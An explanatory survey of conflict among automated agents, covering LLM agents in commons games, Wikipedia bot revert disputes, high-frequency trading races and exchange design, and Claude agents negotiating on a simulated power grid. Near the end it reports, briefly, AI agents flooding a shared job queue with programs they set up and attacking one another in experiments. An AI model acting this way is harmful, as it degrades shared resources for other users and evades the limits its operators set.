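### The same model in different company

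*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer language models in variations on Commons Harvest and Clean Up. The agents had to work out some of the rules, and they played each map five times while keeping notes. In Commons Harvest, every team of five copies of the same model emptied the orchard before time ran out. Claude Opus 5.5 made the orchard last much longer than the other models did by waiting for apples to regrow. From the third attempt on, though, almost all of its agents had concluded that rivals would take whatever they left.

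When Claude played with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did for teams of the other models. But in the river-cleaning game with the same four models, Claude kept cleaning after two of them had almost stopped, and it earned far less than it did among copies of itself.

Rivalry in use probably explains much of this difference. If Claude leaves an apple, another agent can eat it, which cancels the benefit of leaving it. But other agents don't use up a clean river by picking the apples that grow beside it, so Claude still benefited from cleaning it. The comparison changes the game while keeping the models and the style of prompt roughly constant, so it is better evidence of the environment's influence than a comparison between models would be. However, it covers only three maps per game, and it measures over-use and free-riding,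 not attacks.

Over time, an environment can also affect which agents remain in it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models write strategies for a common pool and two other dilemmas. Half of the prompts asked for strategies that served the group, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for selfish ones. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and type of prompt was earning more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone earned little.

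## Automated programs that share real systems

The simulated users who copied each other's strategies could respond to poor results only by switching to a strategy that earned more. People who run programs on real systems can also repair a program, block it or change the rules for how it interacts with other programs. Researchers have studied two such systems in detail, Wikipedia with its maintenance bots and stock exchanges with their trading programs. Anyone can easily undo a Wikipedia edit, but a trade normally stands once the exchange has matched the two orders.

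### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia's bots are programs that edit from their own accounts. Some correct spelling, some remove vandalism, and many maintain links between pages. Their operators need approval for each task, and no bot benefits when another fails.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) covered 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly the site's first ten years. It measured disagreement by counting reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human editor reverted other people 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years.

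Bots edit far more than people do, so these totals exaggerate how prone bots were to conflict. On the English edition, about 0.2 per cent of bots' edits reverted another bot, while about 8 per cent of people's edits reverted another person. But among pairs with any reverts between them, both members reverted each other in 46 per cent of bot pairs, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs.

Reverts typically came about a month apart. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) explains that bots move through the encyclopedia almost at random, so the pace depends on how often two bots with conflicting instructions reach the same page. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built to help the same encyclopedia could disagree continuously, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

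### What the reverts were for

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examines what bots were doing when they reverted each other. In March 2013, for example, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. Wikipedia had moved the links between its language editions into a central database, and Addbot was deleting the old copies. Editors had discussed and approved the job in advance, but a count of reverts would make it the largest bot fight on record.

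Another case involved a page that only redirected readers to the article on Japan–United States relations. When an editor put spaces around the dash in the article's title, a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the text that Xqbot had replaced, so it counts as a revert, but the two bots were doing the same job with the same code, and any disagreement was between the editors.

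Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions of Wikipedia, up to the end of 2016. In 93.9 per cent of them, the two bots never reverted each other again on that article. Half of the reverts came more than two months after the original edit. Repairs to redirects and language links made up 95.8 per cent of the reverts.

These figures are compatible with the 46 per cent of pairs that reverted each other, because Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair's reverts across the whole encyclopedia. Two redirect bots could easily undo each other's work on different pages without contesting the same page.

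To estimate how many reverts were real conflicts, Geiger and Halfaker sorted them by the short notes that bots leave with each edit and checked random samples by hand. They put the share at no more than 4 per cent. When they excluded the types they had identified as routine and counted only repeated reverts on the same page within 180 days, the estimate fell to about 0.5 per cent, or 3,007 reverts.

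Conflicts may have made up a larger share of reverts in the years that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. About two-fifths of the English reverts that Geiger and Halfaker collected date from 2013, when bots were removing old language links, and this routine work lowers the percentage of conflicts. The bots' notes can also be wrong, since a bot writes whatever its developer programmed it to write. Even so, most of the reverts seem to have been routine maintenance.

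### The fights that were real

The table shows four cases in which bots did work against each other.

| Bots | Cause | Extent | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathbot and FrescoBot** | Mathbot wrote links in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them | 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 | Mathbot's developer changed the code |
| **AnomieBOT and CyberBot II** | A bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT restored | 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 on one page in four days | CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug |
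| **Cydebot and RussBot** | An administrator gave new instructions to one bot but not the other | A short series of reverts over the category for a games console | RussBot's developer corrected the instructions |
| **Mathbot and several link-fixing bots** | Mathbot's lists linked to redirects, which the other bots replaced | A two-month debate among editors, 17,500 words long | Mathbot kept separate lists for the mathematicians who wanted such links |

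These bots' tasks were incompatible on particular pages, but the bots did not try to disable each other or protect their own edits. FrescoBot would have shortened the links no matter who had written them, and it gained nothing when its version lasted. The agents in Gathering, by contrast, learned to fire because they collected more apples while a rival was away.

The damage stayed small because edits were easy to reverse. This also let a pointless dispute continue, since neither bot used up anything by repeating its edit. Mathbot and FrescoBot kept repeating theirs for two and a half years before anyone noticed. The last dispute in the table ended when Mathbot got a second set of lists, so it passes the rough test for a conflict over means.

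The same record of reverts can thus come from cooperation, a software bug or a real disagreement. Rapid, repeated reverts on one page are better evidence of conflict than the total number of reverts across the encyclopedia. It also helps to ask whether an agent would have acted differently without the other. Firing a beam in Gathering is easier to interpret than a revert, because the beam's only use is to remove the other agent.

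### A race on the stock exchange

Several bots repair redirects on Wikipedia, and it doesn't matter which reaches a page first, because one repair completes the task for all of them. On most stock exchanges, the first order to arrive gets the trade and the others get nothing. The two systems therefore differ in rivalry as well as reversibility, so comparing them can't show how much either property matters by itself.

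Some trading firms post standing offers to buy and sell, and earn the spread between the two prices. Suppose one firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each, and public news raises their value to £10.01. The firm and four equally fast rivals see the news at the same moment. The firm tries to cancel its offer, and the rivals try to buy. The exchange processes the five messages one at a time, so the firm has a one in five chance of cancelling before a rival buys.

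The firm that posted the offer has an expected loss of four-fifths of £10, or £8, and each of the other four firms can expect to gain £2. To cover such losses, firms that post offers charge everyone a wider spread. A firm slightly faster than the rest would win every time, so each has a reason to pay for a faster connection. If they all buy the same one, each again has a one in five chance of winning.

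Ordinary market data show who won a race but omit the losers' messages, which arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained those messages too for *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Their data cover about 2.2 billion messages from 43 days of trading on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. In their main analysis, a race required at least two participants to go after the same share at the same price at almost the same time, with at least one success and one failure. Unless otherwise stated, the table gives results for the 100 largest companies.

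| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| **Races per company per day** | 537, or about one a minute |
| **Most common winning margin** | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| **Share of trading volume** | 22% |
| **Average value of a race** | About £2 |
| **Estimated value of all races in UK shares** | About £60 million a year |
| **Estimated value of all races in shares worldwide** | About $5 billion a year |

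The cost to any one investor is small, about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade outside the races. Investors who trade large amounts are affected much more, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. The worldwide figure is less certain than the British one because it extends results from one exchange to all the others. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how a race is defined.

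Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They took 80 per cent of the offers taken in races but had posted only 42 per cent of those offers, so on balance they gained at the expense of slower firms. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that reached the exchange slightly later won because small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

These races are closer to conflict than two fleets hurrying to catch fish, because the buyer's profit is the other firm's loss and a faster connection helps in a race only if the firm's message arrives first. However, the firms all want money, so the races, like the apple games, can't show how often agents with unrelated goals would clash.

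### Trading in batches

Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the arms race on the rules of the exchange. They propose that the exchange collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price, instead of processing each order as it arrives. The traders, their goals and their technology would stay the same.

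In the example above, the firm that made the offer would usually have time to cancel it before the batch closed. A rival that was 10 millionths of a second faster would benefit only when the news came so late that the rival's message got into the batch and the firm's did not. If news were equally likely to come at any moment, that would happen about once in 10,000 times. Firms would have much less reason to pay for such a small advantage.

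Even if a firm failed to cancel its offer, several buyers could compete for it in the same batch. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2021) finds that faster trading brings more of these buyers into each auction, and that competition between them narrows the spread. In the paper's model, longer batches narrow the spread too.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) raises several objections to frequent batch auctions. Traders would have to wait for each auction to learn whether they had traded, which could slow the correction of wrong prices. The exchange would also need another way to choose between orders at the same price. If it divided trades in proportion to order size, traders would have a reason to send larger orders than they wanted, and competition over size could replace competition over speed.

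The best evidence comes from Taiwan, where the stock exchange matched orders in batches about every five seconds until 23 March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) and a study by Citadel Securities reached opposite conclusions about how the switch affected costs.

| After the switch to continuous trading | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
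|---|---|---|
| **Comparison market** | South Korea | Hong Kong |
| **Trading volume** | Rose | Rose 95%, against 80% in Hong Kong |
| **Cost of trading** | Rose overall | Fell |
| **Other results** | Firms posting offers lost more to traders who picked off outdated prices | The number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled |

Indriawan and colleagues' result fits the theory better, partly because costs rose most for the most frequently traded shares. For less active shares, other savings cancelled out the increase. Citadel Securities has a commercial interest in continuous trading, and its evidence on costs is less direct. Batch auctions have no quoted spread, so Citadel used short-term price swings as a substitute, and these fell only from 0.0147 to 0.0139 per cent. The increase in shares on offer is stronger evidence, because Hong Kong had no similar increase.

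Neither study isolates the effect of changing the matching rule. The switch came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the exchange introduced new order types at the same time. Its old batches lasted about 50 times as long as those that Cramton and colleagues suggest. Neither study used data on failed messages, which are needed to count races before and after the switch.

Jagannathan, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that batch auctions have not caught on despite their apparent advantages, and calls for market experiments to find out why. Indriawan and colleagues suggest one reason. Exchanges earn more when people trade more, and races add to trading volume, so an exchange that ended races could lose income.

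### Delays that protect one side

Some exchanges keep continuous trading but slow down certain orders. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) reports that two Canadian exchanges introduced delays of 1 to 9 thousandths of a second in 2015 for traders who accept other people's offers. Delaying every message equally would not change the order in which messages arrive. Delaying only the buyer in the example would give the firm that made the offer time to withdraw it, much like a brief period in which an owner can undo a capture.

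Le Moign (2024) studied a one-sided delay that the European exchange Eurex introduced in 2019 for options on French shares (*Securing Passive Liquidity*). It became easier to trade on Eurex without moving the price, compared with similar trading elsewhere. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* reports a similar result from Betfair, a betting exchange that has delayed bets for more than a decade. When Betfair lengthened the delay, spreads narrowed and people placed more bets.

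Both results suggest that a small change in the rules can protect people who post offers, without changing what anyone wants. They don't show that firms spent less on speed. A firm may still want to be first to cancel an offer, or first to trade on another exchange that has no delay.

### AI agents on a simulated power grid

AI agents based on language models may soon make similar claims on shared equipment. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) put two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in charge of separate tasks on a simulated power grid with diesel generators and batteries. One agent tried to keep costs down, and the other tried to save reserves for emergencies.

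The test covered an evening hour when the cost agent aimed to run the generators and sell power from the batteries, while the reserve agent aimed to save fuel and charge the batteries. The table shows the agents' starting positions in megawatts and the agreement they reached in one trial by negotiating directly.

| | Diesel generation | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost agent's first choice** | 0.6 | Discharge 0.338 |
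| **Reserve agent's first choice** | 0 | Charge 0.338 |
| **Halfway between them** | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Agreement after five rounds** | 0 | Discharge 0.235 |

The agents did better than meeting halfway on every disagreement, and the result resembles a trade. The reserve agent got exactly what it wanted from the generators, and the cost agent got most of what it wanted from the batteries, which mattered more to its goal.

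In another version, a fixed formula combined the two agents' proposals and gave more weight to an agent that had moved towards the last compromise. Moving from 4 units away to 2 would double an agent's weight. In the trial that Poudel and colleagues describe, the agents did not agree within ten rounds. The reserve agent made smaller and smaller concessions because it would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. The formula then imposed its last compromise.

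The agents in this experiment made incompatible demands, but they did not come into conflict. They could only make proposals, and they were instructed to balance their own goals against the need for compromise. An extra battery would not have made their demands compatible, because the reserve agent would have proposed charging that one too.

In Anthropic's tests from the first section, agents sharing a crowded job queue merely interfered with each other, while agents rewriting one program in three languages attacked each other. Those were experiments too, so they don't show how often agents with separate tasks interfere with each other in ordinary use.

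It is also unclear whether these conflicts are between the programs or between the people behind them. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that trading programs rigidly follow strategies that people wrote, so a market full of them is a society of the firms that run them. Geiger and Halfaker similarly treat each Wikipedia bot and its developer as a unit, and the bot fights they found ended when people talked to each other or corrected the code.

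That remedy may work less well for agents that choose their own methods. Lee and colleagues warn that a system for taking turns may work for a few agents but fail for many if the agents learn to get ahead by flooding it with messages. The agents in Anthropic's queue flooded it using programs they had set up themselves. A limit on how often each agent could ask for a slot would have made the flooding useless, but a developer could not have prevented it by removing a faulty line from the agents' code.
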